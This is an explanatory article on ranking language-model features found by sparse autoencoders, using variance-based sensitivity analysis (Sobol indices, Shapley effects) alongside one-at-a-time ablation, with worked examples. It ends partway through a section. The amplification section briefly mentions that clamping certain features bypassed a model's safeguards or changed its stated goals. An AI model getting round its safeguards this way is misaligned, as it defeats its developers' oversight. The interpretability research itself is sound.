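# Ranking a model's internal features by behavioural influence with variance-based sensitivity analysis

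## Internal features and the limits of removing them one at a time

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Interpretability researchers study what these activations represent and which parts of them drive a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request. Variance-based sensitivity analysis is one way to identify the parts that drive a behaviour. It comes from the study of mathematical models with many uncertain inputs, and it ranks the inputs by the share of the output's variation that each accounts for, including variation that appears only when several inputs change together. In a neural network, the inputs are internal features and the output is a number that measures the behaviour.

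In the usual, simpler test, a researcher removes one feature, records what changes, and restores it before removing the next. This works well when features act separately, but fails when they can substitute for one another or act only in combination. The argument for variance-based methods starts from these failures.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Neurons, the units of a network that each output one number, make poor variables because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the likely cause, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has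 dimensions. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that the researcher treats as one variable, and it most often comes from a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes the activation $h$ and computes one value for every direction in the dictionary:

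$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the two $b$ terms are learned weights. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the $z_i$, which in the simplest version is a constant times their sum. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy activations without separating them into distinct features. If the penalty is too heavy, $\hat h$ loses information from $h$.

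The dictionaries are very large, but only a small fraction of their features are active on each token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released open SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with between about 16,000 and 1 million features and training targets of 10 to 150 active at once.

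*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the researcher chooses the width of the dictionary. Nobody knows how many features the model really has, so these directions should not be taken for the model's own list of concepts. For that reason, McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for the hypothetical features of the model itself. The choice of width also affects which features are found. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all when asked. The eleven San Francisco features are also obvious candidates for the redundancy that removing one feature at a time misses.

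Features differ from components, which are parts of the architecture. An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer is a component that transforms each position's activation separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for the combined output of the attention heads, for the MLP output and for the residual stream, so one component's output can contain many features, and a feature can draw on several heads. Features also differ from individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

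### Ways of intervening on a feature

To test what a feature does, a researcher changes its value while the model is running and lets the later layers compute with the altered activation. One formula covers most of the variants:

$$\tilde h = h + (v - z_i)\, d_i$$

One way to edit a feature is to change its value from $z_i$ to $v$ and leave everything else in the activation as it was, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) uses this method. The alternative is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ and edit that, which adds the reconstruction error to every run.

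Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution $z_i d_i$. Mean ablation sets $v$ to the feature's average over a dataset. For neurons and attention heads, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning there. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts zero ablation for SAE features because they are normally zero. Mean ablation can also put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. For example, if the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their joint mean is the centre of the circle.

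Replacing an activation with one from another prompt avoids some of these problems. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an internal activation, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. Any change in the answer is then due to what differs between the two prompts, here the landmark, and not to what they share, such as the language and the type of question. The replacement values also come from a real run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that replacing activations with zeros or means pushes the model too far from activations it could actually have. Such activations are called off-manifold, and a strange output after the edit may be due more to the unrealistic activation than to the role of the feature.

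Amplification instead turns a feature up. One form adds a multiple of the decoder direction, $\tilde h = h + \alpha d_i$, which shifts the activation by the same amount on every prompt. The other clamps the feature, fixing $v$ at a chosen value whatever the prompt. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate amplification with a feature for cats, raising its value, decoding, and substituting the new reconstruction for the original activation. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping other features changed the model's stated goals or bypassed its safeguards, which is why amplification interests people who look for unsafe behaviour.

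### A single number for the behaviour

All of these interventions need something to measure. The behaviour score is a single number that the researcher computes from the model's output, and its changes are what a ranking of features has to explain. A common choice is the difference between two logits. A logit is the raw value that a model assigns to each possible next token before converting these values into probabilities. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use

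$$g = \text{Logit}(\text{"Paris"}) - \text{Logit}(\text{"Rome"})$$

where "Rome" is a foil, a wrong answer of the same type. A score of 3 means that the model considers "Paris" about twenty times as probable as "Rome", since the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^3$. The subtraction cancels whatever raises both cities equally, so a feature that only signals "a city comes next" has no effect on the score.

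Measuring effects in probability distorts comparisons. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. The logit difference changes more evenly, because each component adds its part to the residual stream and the difference is a nearly linear function of that sum. However, when the model strongly favours the wrong answer, any damage that flattens its predictions improves the logit difference, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

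### One-at-a-time ablation

With features, an intervention and a score in hand, the standard procedure is short. Run the model on a prompt without interference and record the score. Remove feature 1, run the model again and record the new score. Restore feature 1, remove feature 2, and continue down the list. The effect of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = g(\text{nothing removed}) - g(\text{only } i \text{ removed})$$

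Averaging $\Delta_i$ over many prompts and sorting by size gives a ranking.

Removing features one at a time is popular for good reasons. For $K$ features it needs $K+1$ runs per prompt, so 16 features take 17 runs, whereas trying every subset would take 65,536. The researcher changes a feature and observes the effect, which is better causal evidence than finding that the feature tends to be active when the behaviour occurs. The result is also easy to interpret, because if only one thing changed, the difference in the score must come from it. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, list this ease of interpretation among the reasons modellers in many fields keep using one-at-a-time designs, even though statisticians have long advised against them.

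Researchers still rank features by removing them one at a time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses zero ablation to pick out the 50 most influential features in each of nine language models, then adds up their separate effects. In GPT-2 the total is 4.834 nats (units of prediction error) per prediction. The paper warns against reading its ratios of such sums as a causal decomposition of the loss, and one of its experiments illustrates why. The experiment splits each feature's contribution into two parts, one along the main axis of variation in the activations and one perpendicular to it, and removes each part separately. In the small model Pythia-70M, removing only the perpendicular parts increased prediction error more than removing the whole contributions did, by 1.961 nats against 1.862. Since the effects of removing a single feature's two parts do not add up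 to the effect of removing the whole, there is little reason to expect the separate effects of 50 features to add up to their combined effect.

### When either is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose two features, A and B, affect a behaviour that scores 4 when fully present and 0 when absent. The table gives the score under every combination of removals, for three ways in which A and B might work together.

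| How A and B combine | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Each adds its own part | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, one-at-a-time ablation gives both features an effect of zero, although the behaviour depends on them entirely. Mueller explains the problem with an old example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. Networks can show a graded version of this problem. If two features both push a later unit towards its ceiling, removing either one barely lowers the unit's activation, so each appears to have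 little influence.

A related case is preemption, where the second cause is idle until the first one fails. Some attention heads act as backups, taking over part of another head's job when a researcher ablates it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The original head then appears less than a third as important as it is, and the backup appears to do nothing when ablated alone.

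The second row has the opposite problem. Removing either feature destroys the behaviour, so each is credited with all of it, and the separate effects sum to 8 when the joint effect is only 4. Each measurement is correct, because both A and B are necessary. The mistake is to treat the measurements as shares, for instance by reporting that the top ten features "account for" some percentage of a behaviour. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is +4 in the first row, −4 in the second and zero in the third.

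In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the three rows as logic gates, which they call OR, AND and ADDER, and prove that removal recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. In the language-model circuits they examined, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task required. One remedy is to start with everything removed and restore one feature at a time. Restoring either A or B then brings back the whole behaviour in the first row, but restoring only one has no effect in the second row, so this method misses A and B there. Mueller recommends using both directions, ablating features that are active and injecting ones that are not. This covers all four combinations of two features, but only 34 of the 65,536 combinations of 16 features.

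How much this matters in practice depends on how often features behave like the first two rows. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and thought that several causes of one effect would usually add up, as in the third row. This isn't guaranteed, because the layers after an SAE's linear decoder are nonlinear. Ma and colleagues prove that separate effects add exactly if the rest of the computation is a linear function plus a constant over the activations tested.

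### Local and global sensitivity

Engineers and environmental modellers faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. Sensitivity analysis studies how variation in a system's inputs produces variation in its output. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues trace its roots to the statistical design of experiments in the early twentieth century and date its emergence as a field to the 1970s and 1980s, when computer models became common. A local analysis measures the effect of changing one input around a nominal point while the others stay at their usual values, whereas a global analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole range. One-at-a-time ablation is a local analysis whose nominal point is the intact model.

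A local analysis covers less of the input space as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture three inputs as the sides of a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre to its limits reaches the faces but never the corners, and all the points lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the volume. They consider a one-at-a-time analysis perfunctory unless the model is proven to be linear.

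Global methods require the analyst to specify how the inputs vary. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) counts the absence of this requirement as an advantage of local methods. In an engineering model, the specified variation usually expresses uncertainty about the true value of an input, such as a soil parameter. A feature's value on a given prompt is known exactly, so the researcher has to choose an intervention distribution, which is a rule for setting the feature values jointly at random. The resulting ranking depends on that rule.

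For the two features in the table, the simplest such rule removes each with probability one half, independently of the other. If either feature is enough, removing A causes no drop while B is present and a drop of 4 when B is gone. If both are needed, the drop is 4 while B is present and 0 when B is gone. In the additive case, it is 2 either way. The average drop is 2 in all three cases, so A no longer looks useless in the first or doubly important in the second, but the average alone cannot distinguish the cases. The extent to which A's effect depends on the state of B separates the additive case, where it is zero, from the other two. Sobol indices, the standard variance-based measures, reflect both the average effect and this dependence. They are still the same for "either is enough" and "both are needed", because A's effect is 0 or 4 in each, depending on B. To separate those two, the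 researcher has to check the sign of the interaction, which shows whether removing A causes a larger drop when B is gone or when B is present.

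## How variance is divided among features

Suppose a researcher selects $K$ features and independently switches each one on or off at random in every run. The behaviour score then differs from run to run, and its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, measures how much it differs. Variance-based analysis splits this variance into parts due to single features, pairs and larger sets. The indices used to rank features are sums of these parts.

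### Splitting the score into terms

The method grew out of the analysis of variance, which statisticians developed for farm experiments in the 1920s. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, illustrates it with invented potato yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The average yield over all twelve combinations is 123 kg. The third fertiliser gives 19.4 kg more than that on average, and the first variety gives 1.1 kg less. Adding both effects to the average predicts 141.3 kg for that combination, but its listed yield is 151.8 kg. The remaining 10.5 kg is the interaction between that fertiliser and that variety.

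The same subtraction works for a behaviour score $g$. Let $X_i$ be the state of feature $i$. Then

$$g(X) = g_0 + \sum_i g_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots + g_{12\dots K}(X_1,\dots,X_K)$$

where the first few terms are

$$g_0 = E[g], \qquad g_i = E[g \mid X_i] - g_0, \qquad g_{ij} = E[g \mid X_i, X_j] - g_i - g_j - g_0$$

$E[g]$ is the average score over all runs, and $E[g \mid X_i]$ is the average over the runs in which feature $i$ has a given state. The term for a larger set of features is the average score given the states of those features, minus the terms for every smaller set inside it. With $K$ features there are $2^K$ terms, including the constant $E[g]$.

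This is the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition. Owen traces it to Hoeffding (1948), who broke a function into these pieces, and to Ilya Sobol' (1969), who built the pieces from simple wave-like functions. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol' (1990) proposed using random sampling to estimate how sensitive a function is to any group of its inputs. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol' (2001) considered the sensitivity indices themselves "more or less evident" and the sampling method the main breakthrough.

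The variance splits cleanly because each term averages to zero over any one of its own features. Take two different terms, say $g_A$ and $g_{AB}$, and multiply them. Feature B appears in only one of the two. Averaging over B first makes $g_{AB}$ vanish while $g_A$ stays constant, so the product averages to zero. The same argument works for any two different terms, since at least one feature always appears in one and not the other. Terms whose products average to zero are orthogonal, and the variance of a sum of such terms is the sum of their variances:

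$$\text{Var}(g) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots K}$$

Here $V_i$ is the variance of $g_i$, $V_{ij}$ is the variance of $g_{ij}$, and so on. The argument assumes that the features are independent. If A and B tended to be on together, fixing A would change the probability that B is on, and the products would no longer cancel.

### First-order, second-order and total indices

The first-order index is the share of the variance that one feature explains on its own:

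$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\text{Var}(g)} = \frac{\text{Var}(E[g \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, interprets the numerator as the average reduction in the score's variance once the state of feature $i$ is known. An index of 0.3 therefore means that learning whether the feature is on reduces this variance by 30% on average.

The second-order index, $S_{ij} = V_{ij}/\text{Var}(g)$, is the share of variance that two features explain together beyond what each explains alone. Third-order and higher indices follow the same pattern.

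The total index adds up every share in which the feature takes part:

$$T_i = \sum_{u \,\ni\, i} S_u = \frac{E[\text{Var}(g \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

The sum runs over all sets $u$ that contain feature $i$, and $X_{\sim i}$ stands for the states of all the other features. The total index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if every feature except $i$ were known. It is usually credited to Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*. A feature among 16 belongs to 32,768 sets, but their shares don't have to be estimated one by one. Jansen shows that the numerator equals half the average squared difference between two runs that differ only in a fresh random draw of feature $i$.

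The separate shares add up to 1. The first-order indices add up to 1 or less because they leave out interactions, and the total indices add up to 1 or more because they count a pair's share twice and a triple's three times. Sobol' warns that ranking by first-order indices is not enough when their sum is far below 1. For example, if the inputs are amounts of two chemical elements, each may have a small index while the pair has a large one, because the compounds that matter contain both.

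A wide gap between a feature's total and first-order indices indicates that its effect depends on other features. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) compares the two indices for regions of images given to a classifier. In a photograph of a lynx, one region was important only if an eye was also visible.

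For features that are on half the time, both indices have a simple link to ablation. Let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in the score when the researcher removes feature $i$. This drop may differ according to which other features are on. A quantity that takes two values a distance $\Delta$ apart, with equal probability, has variance $\Delta^2/4$, so

$$S_i = \frac{(E[\Delta_i])^2}{4\,\text{Var}(g)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E[\Delta_i^2]}{4\,\text{Var}(g)}$$

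The first-order index is the square of the average drop $\Delta_i$, divided by $4\,\text{Var}(g)$. The total index is the average of $\Delta_i^2$, divided by the same quantity, so it exceeds the first-order index by $\text{Var}(\Delta_i)/(4\,\text{Var}(g))$. One-at-a-time ablation measures $\Delta_i$ only once, with all the other features on.

### An example with three features

Let features A, B and C each be on with probability one half, and let the score be

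$$g = (A \text{ or } B) + 0.5\,C$$

where "A or B" is 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise. With everything on, the score is 1.5. Ablating A leaves it at 1.5, because B is still on, and ablating B leaves it at 1.5 as well. Ablating C lowers it to 1. One-at-a-time ablation therefore ranks C first, with an effect of 0.5, and gives A and B nothing.

For the variance, list the eight equally likely states. With A and B both off, the score is 0 or 0.5, depending on C. In each of the other three combinations of A and B it is 1 or 1.5. The mean is

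$$\frac{0 + 0.5 + 3(1) + 3(1.5)}{8} = 1$$

and the variance is

$$\frac{1^2 + 0.5^2 + 3(0^2) + 3(0.5^2)}{8} = 0.25$$

The next step is to average the score with the state of one feature fixed. If A is on, "A or B" is always 1 and C adds 0.25 on average, so the mean score is 1.25. If A is off, "A or B" is 1 only when B is on, so the mean is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The term $g_A$ is therefore +0.25 or −0.25, with variance 0.0625, and the first-order index of A is 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25. B has the same index by symmetry. The mean score is also 1.25 when C is on and 0.75 when it is off, so its index is 0.25 as well.

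The three first-order indices sum to 0.75, so interactions account for the other 0.25. All of it belongs to A and B, since C adds the same 0.5 whatever the others do. Writing $s_A = +1$ when A is on and $-1$ when it is off, and likewise for B and C, gives the whole decomposition in one line:

$$g = 1 + 0.25\,s_A + 0.25\,s_B + 0.25\,s_C - 0.25\,s_A s_B$$

The four terms after the constant each have variance 0.0625, a quarter of the total. A's total index is 0.5, its own quarter plus the quarter it shares with B. B's is also 0.5, and C's is 0.25.

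Computing the indices from the ablation drops gives the same values. Removing A lowers $g$ by 0 when B is on and by 1 when B is off, so the average drop and the average squared drop are both 0.5. Since $4\,\text{Var}(g) = 1$, A's first-order index is the square of the average drop, $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and its total index is the average squared drop, 0.5. Removing C always lowers $g$ by 0.5, so both of its indices are 0.25.

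The total indices thus rank A and B above C, the reverse of the order from ablation. The first-order indices rank all three equally, which already corrects the ablation order in part, but they leave out half of A and B's influence.

### Shapley effects

Neither index divides the variance exactly. In the example, the first-order indices leave out the shared quarter and the total indices count it twice. Shapley effects split it between A and B. They apply a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the increase in earnings when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. In 2014, Owen proposed treating the inputs of a function as the team and the variance they explain as the earnings. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, by Song, Nelson and Staum, developed the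 theory and named the measure.

Let $\text{val}(u) = \text{Var}(E[g \mid X_u])/\text{Var}(g)$ be the share of variance that a set of features $u$ explains. The Shapley effect of feature $i$ is then

$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{u \,\not\ni\, i} \binom{K-1}{|u|}^{-1} \big[\text{val}(u \cup \{i\}) - \text{val}(u)\big]$$

where $|u|$ is the number of features in $u$. In the example, A or B alone explains 0.25 and the two together explain 0.75. A therefore adds 0.25 if it joins before B and 0.5 if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the Shapley effect of A is 0.375. B also gets 0.375, C gets 0.25, and the three add up to 1.

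For independent features, the formula reduces to a much simpler one, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate from Owen's earlier paper:

$$Sh_i = \sum_{u \,\ni\, i} \frac{S_u}{|u|}$$

Each pair's share splits into halves, each triple's into thirds, and so on. Since the first-order index counts none of a feature's interactions and the total index counts all of them in full, the Shapley effect must lie between the two:

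$$S_i \le Sh_i \le T_i$$

*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) points out that, for independent inputs, Shapley effects are worth computing only when the gap between their two bounds, the first-order and total indices, is large. It also gives a quick check: if all the first-order and total indices sum to 2, only pairs interact. This works because single and pair shares each count twice in that sum, while a triple's share counts three times. When only pairs interact, each pair's share is split equally between its two inputs, so an input's Shapley effect is the midpoint of its two indices. In the example, the sum is 0.75 + 1.25 = 2, so the Shapley effect of A is (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375.

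Machine-learning researchers are more likely to know the ordinary Shapley value, on which the SHAP method is based. It divides the score itself among the features, rather than the score's variance. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) compares several versions. In the simplest, the value assigned to a set of features is the score with those features on and all others off, minus the score with every feature off.

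The ordinary Shapley value divides the score's rise from 0 to 1.5 among the three features. Whichever of A and B is added first raises the score by 1, and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.5 on average. C always adds 0.5, so the ordinary Shapley value ranks all three equally, while the Shapley effects rank A and B above C. "A or B" contributes twice as much as C to the full score but three times as much to the variance (0.1875 against 0.0625), because variance gives more weight to larger swings.

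| Feature | Drop when ablated alone | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Ordinary Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.5 |

Borgonovo and colleagues recommend the ordinary value for explaining why two outputs differ, and variance-based measures for measuring an input's overall importance across a dataset.

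### How far such a ranking is principled

The arithmetic behind a variance-based ranking is principled. If the features are independent and the score has finite variance, the score has exactly one decomposition of this kind into orthogonal terms. No share is negative, and the shares sum to 1. A feature that never affects the score gets zero on every index. Owen and Prieur show that relabelling a feature's values, or measuring them in other units, leaves its Shapley effect unchanged.

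Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing earnings shares out the whole amount, gives equal shares to interchangeable members, gives nothing to members who never add anything, and is additive, meaning that when two sets of earnings are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares of the two sets. One-at-a-time ablation fails the first condition in the example, since its effects sum to 0.5 but removing everything lowers the score by 1.5.

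Additivity here applies to sums of explained variance rather than sums of scores, because the variance of a sum of scores is generally not the sum of their variances. The ordinary Shapley value for a difference between two logits is the value for the first logit minus the value for the second, but Shapley effects can't be subtracted this way. For example, a feature that raises the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" equally can account for most of the variance in each and still have no effect on the difference. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, accept this loss of linearity as a consequence of using a variance-based measure. They also note that giving interchangeable inputs equal shares is controversial, because treating inputs symmetrically can hide known causal relations between them.

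No theorem settles whether variance is the right quantity to divide, or how often each feature should be off. In the three-feature example, the second choice can change the ranking. If every feature is off with probability $q$ instead of one half, the numerator of A's total index is $q \cdot q(1-q)$, because switching A matters only when B is off. The numerator for C is $0.25\,q(1-q)$, so A ranks above C only if $q$ is greater than one quarter. If each feature is off in 10% of runs, the total indices are about 0.28 for A and B and 0.69 for C, and C ranks first, as it did under one-at-a-time ablation. Each ranking is correct for its own intervention distribution, so a report of a ranking is incomplete if it omits that distribution.

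The choice of index should depend on the researcher's goal. The total index is the one to use for deciding which features can be safely fixed and left out of further study. The error from fixing a group of features is the average squared change in the score, divided by the score's variance. Sobol' proved that this error is never smaller than the group's total index and that, if the fixed values are drawn at random, it is below three times that index with probability at least one half. For a single feature that is on half the time, the error is exactly twice the total index, whichever state the researcher fixes it in. In the example, fixing C gives an error of 0.5, and fixing A gives an error of 1, which means the average squared change equals the score's variance.

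The total index of a group of features cannot exceed the sum of its members' total indices, so twenty features with indices of at most 0.001 each have a joint index of at most 0.02. One-at-a-time ablation provides no such bound, as A and B show. However, the total index is an average over runs, so it can be tiny for a feature that has a large effect in only a few of them. For example, a feature that matters only when ten particular others are all off has an effect in about one run in a thousand.

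Engineers often use the first-order index to decide what to study first, because it identifies the uncertain input whose true value would be most useful to learn. In a network, feature values are already known, so the index instead helps identify features that shift the score in a consistent direction regardless of the other features' values. These features are the easiest to describe separately.

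Ranking features by first-order index can give a different order from ranking them by total index. Suppose the score is 1 when exactly one of A and B is on, plus 0.5 when C is on. Knowing the state of only A or only B doesn't help predict the first part, so both have first-order indices of 0, while C has 0.2. The total indices are 0.8 for both A and B and 0.2 for C. Someone using the first-order ranking would study C and miss the pair responsible for most of the variation.

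Shapley effects are the natural choice for dividing variance among features, because only they sum to the total variance. In the last example, they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They split the variance from an interaction equally between the two features involved, but this is a convention about fairness and doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the interaction.

### What the indices leave out

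All of these indices are built from squares, so they lose the sign of an effect. If C lowered the score by 0.5 instead of raising it, its indices would not change, but its ordinary Shapley value would become −0.5. In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, which uses a small neural network trained on 986 medical insurance premiums, age had the largest Shapley effect over the whole dataset. Their score-based values showed that age lowered premiums for people under 30 and raised them for people over 50.

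The sign of an interaction is lost in the same way, which is why the indices cannot separate "either is enough" from "both are needed". With "A and B" in place of "A or B", the decomposition becomes

$$g = 0.5 + 0.25\,s_A + 0.25\,s_B + 0.25\,s_C + 0.25\,s_A s_B$$

Apart from the constant, only the sign of the last term has changed, and squaring removes that difference. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) prove more generally, in *A note on the Sobol’ indices and interactive criteria*, that when inputs vary smoothly between off and on, each part of the variance is the square of a coefficient like those above, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the size of the set. One-at-a-time ablation does distinguish the two cases, so it is worth keeping alongside the indices.

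The indices depend only on the score that each combination of features produces, so they do not describe the mechanism behind those scores. For example, two features may work in parallel, or one may stay idle until the other fails. If both arrangements produce the same scores, their indices are the same.

A single feature's indices do not identify which features it interacts with. For example, the scores (A or B) + (C or D) and (A or C) + (B or D) pair the same four features differently, but in both, every feature has a first-order index of 1/6, a total index of 1/3 and a Shapley effect of 1/4. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, proposed a separate index for groups of features because Shapley effects provide no information about interactions. Second-order indices also identify the pairs, but 16 features form 120 pairs. When features are correlated,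 Shapley effects also mix interaction with dependence, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out.

Once a pair is known, four runs are enough to find the sign of its interaction for one setting of the other features:

$$g(\text{both on}) - g(\text{only A on}) - g(\text{only B on}) + g(\text{both off})$$

The result is −1 for "A or B" and +1 for "A and B". These signs are opposite to those for the interaction between removals, because this formula compares gains from switching features on. Borgonovo and colleagues call a positive value synergy and a negative one antagonism. The Shapley–Owen value for a pair averages the formula's result over the possible states of the other features.

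## Choosing the features, the score and the range of intervention

Before the first run, a researcher has to choose the features, decide what else changes between runs, set a rule for drawing feature values and pick a score. Each choice can change the ranking, even though the formulas for the indices stay the same.

### Which features to include

Including the whole dictionary is rarely worthwhile, because most features are inactive on any given token and removing them changes nothing. Ma and colleagues select the 16 features with the largest values on each prompt, at one layer and one token position. This takes little compute, but a large value does not guarantee a large influence. The rule would leave out a weakly active feature even if later layers respond strongly to its direction. It also excludes inactive features, which matter if the question is what would happen if they became active.

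Ma and colleagues leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If they rebuilt the model's activation from the retained features alone, even the run with all 16 features in place would not reproduce the original, and studies with different SAEs would have different starting points.

The analyst also has to choose the token positions at which to remove a feature. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts a chosen set of features at every position, using SAEs after every layer. Removing a feature only at the last position leaves its contribution at earlier positions in place, where later attention heads can still use it. Removing it at every position eliminates those earlier contributions too, but the index then doesn't show where in the text the feature mattered.

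A researcher can also switch several features on and off together as one variable. The eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are a natural group. The group's effect then includes any redundancy among them, but the analysis no longer ranks the features within the group. Variables of different kinds are better ranked separately. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares attention heads only with other heads and MLPs only with other MLPs, so that a difference in scale between the two classes isn't mistaken for agreement between two rankings.

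The choice of dictionary affects how much interaction the analysis can find. An SAE might represent "Starbucks" with a combination of "star" and "coffee" features or with a single feature. The combination would appear as an interaction, and the single feature as a first-order effect. *PolySAE* (2026) argues that ordinary SAEs must give such compounds their own features because they can only add features together.

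### What varies between runs

The indices explain the behaviour on a single prompt if that prompt stays fixed and only the features vary. If the features keep their natural values and only the prompts vary, the indices measure how well each feature predicts the score across the dataset, which is not causal evidence. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the output is $X_2$, and $X_2$ is a multiple of $X_1$ plus noise. $X_1$ then has a positive first-order index, although the output does not depend on it directly. Likewise, if two features in the same layer tend to fire together and only one affects the score, both will get a high index.

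If prompts and features both vary, the prompt becomes another input and can account for most of the variance in the score. Suppose the features in the three-feature example have the same effects on every prompt, but half of the prompts score 2 points above average and half score 2 points below. The prompts contribute a variance of 4 and the features 0.25, so A's total index falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, even though A's effect on the score is unchanged. Subtracting each prompt's mean score, or computing the indices separately for each prompt, avoids this problem.

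Results from several prompts can be combined by averaging the indices, or by pooling, which means adding up the variances first and computing the indices from the totals. Suppose feature D accounts for all of the variance on one prompt, where the variance is 0.01, and feature E accounts for all of it on another, where the variance is 1. Averaging gives each feature an index of 0.5, while pooling gives D about 0.01 and E about 0.99. Averaging is better for finding features that matter on many prompts, and pooling for finding those that move the score most overall. Both results apply only to the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a narrow set of prompts for exploring, and a wide set that changes every variable in the hypothesis for confirming one.

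### How to draw the feature values

The simplest rule is an on/off mask, in which each feature independently keeps its normal value with probability $p$ and drops to zero otherwise. Ma and colleagues prove that the variance due to a set of features $u$ is then

$$V_u = [p(1-p)]^{|u|}\,\big(E[\Delta_u g]\big)^2$$

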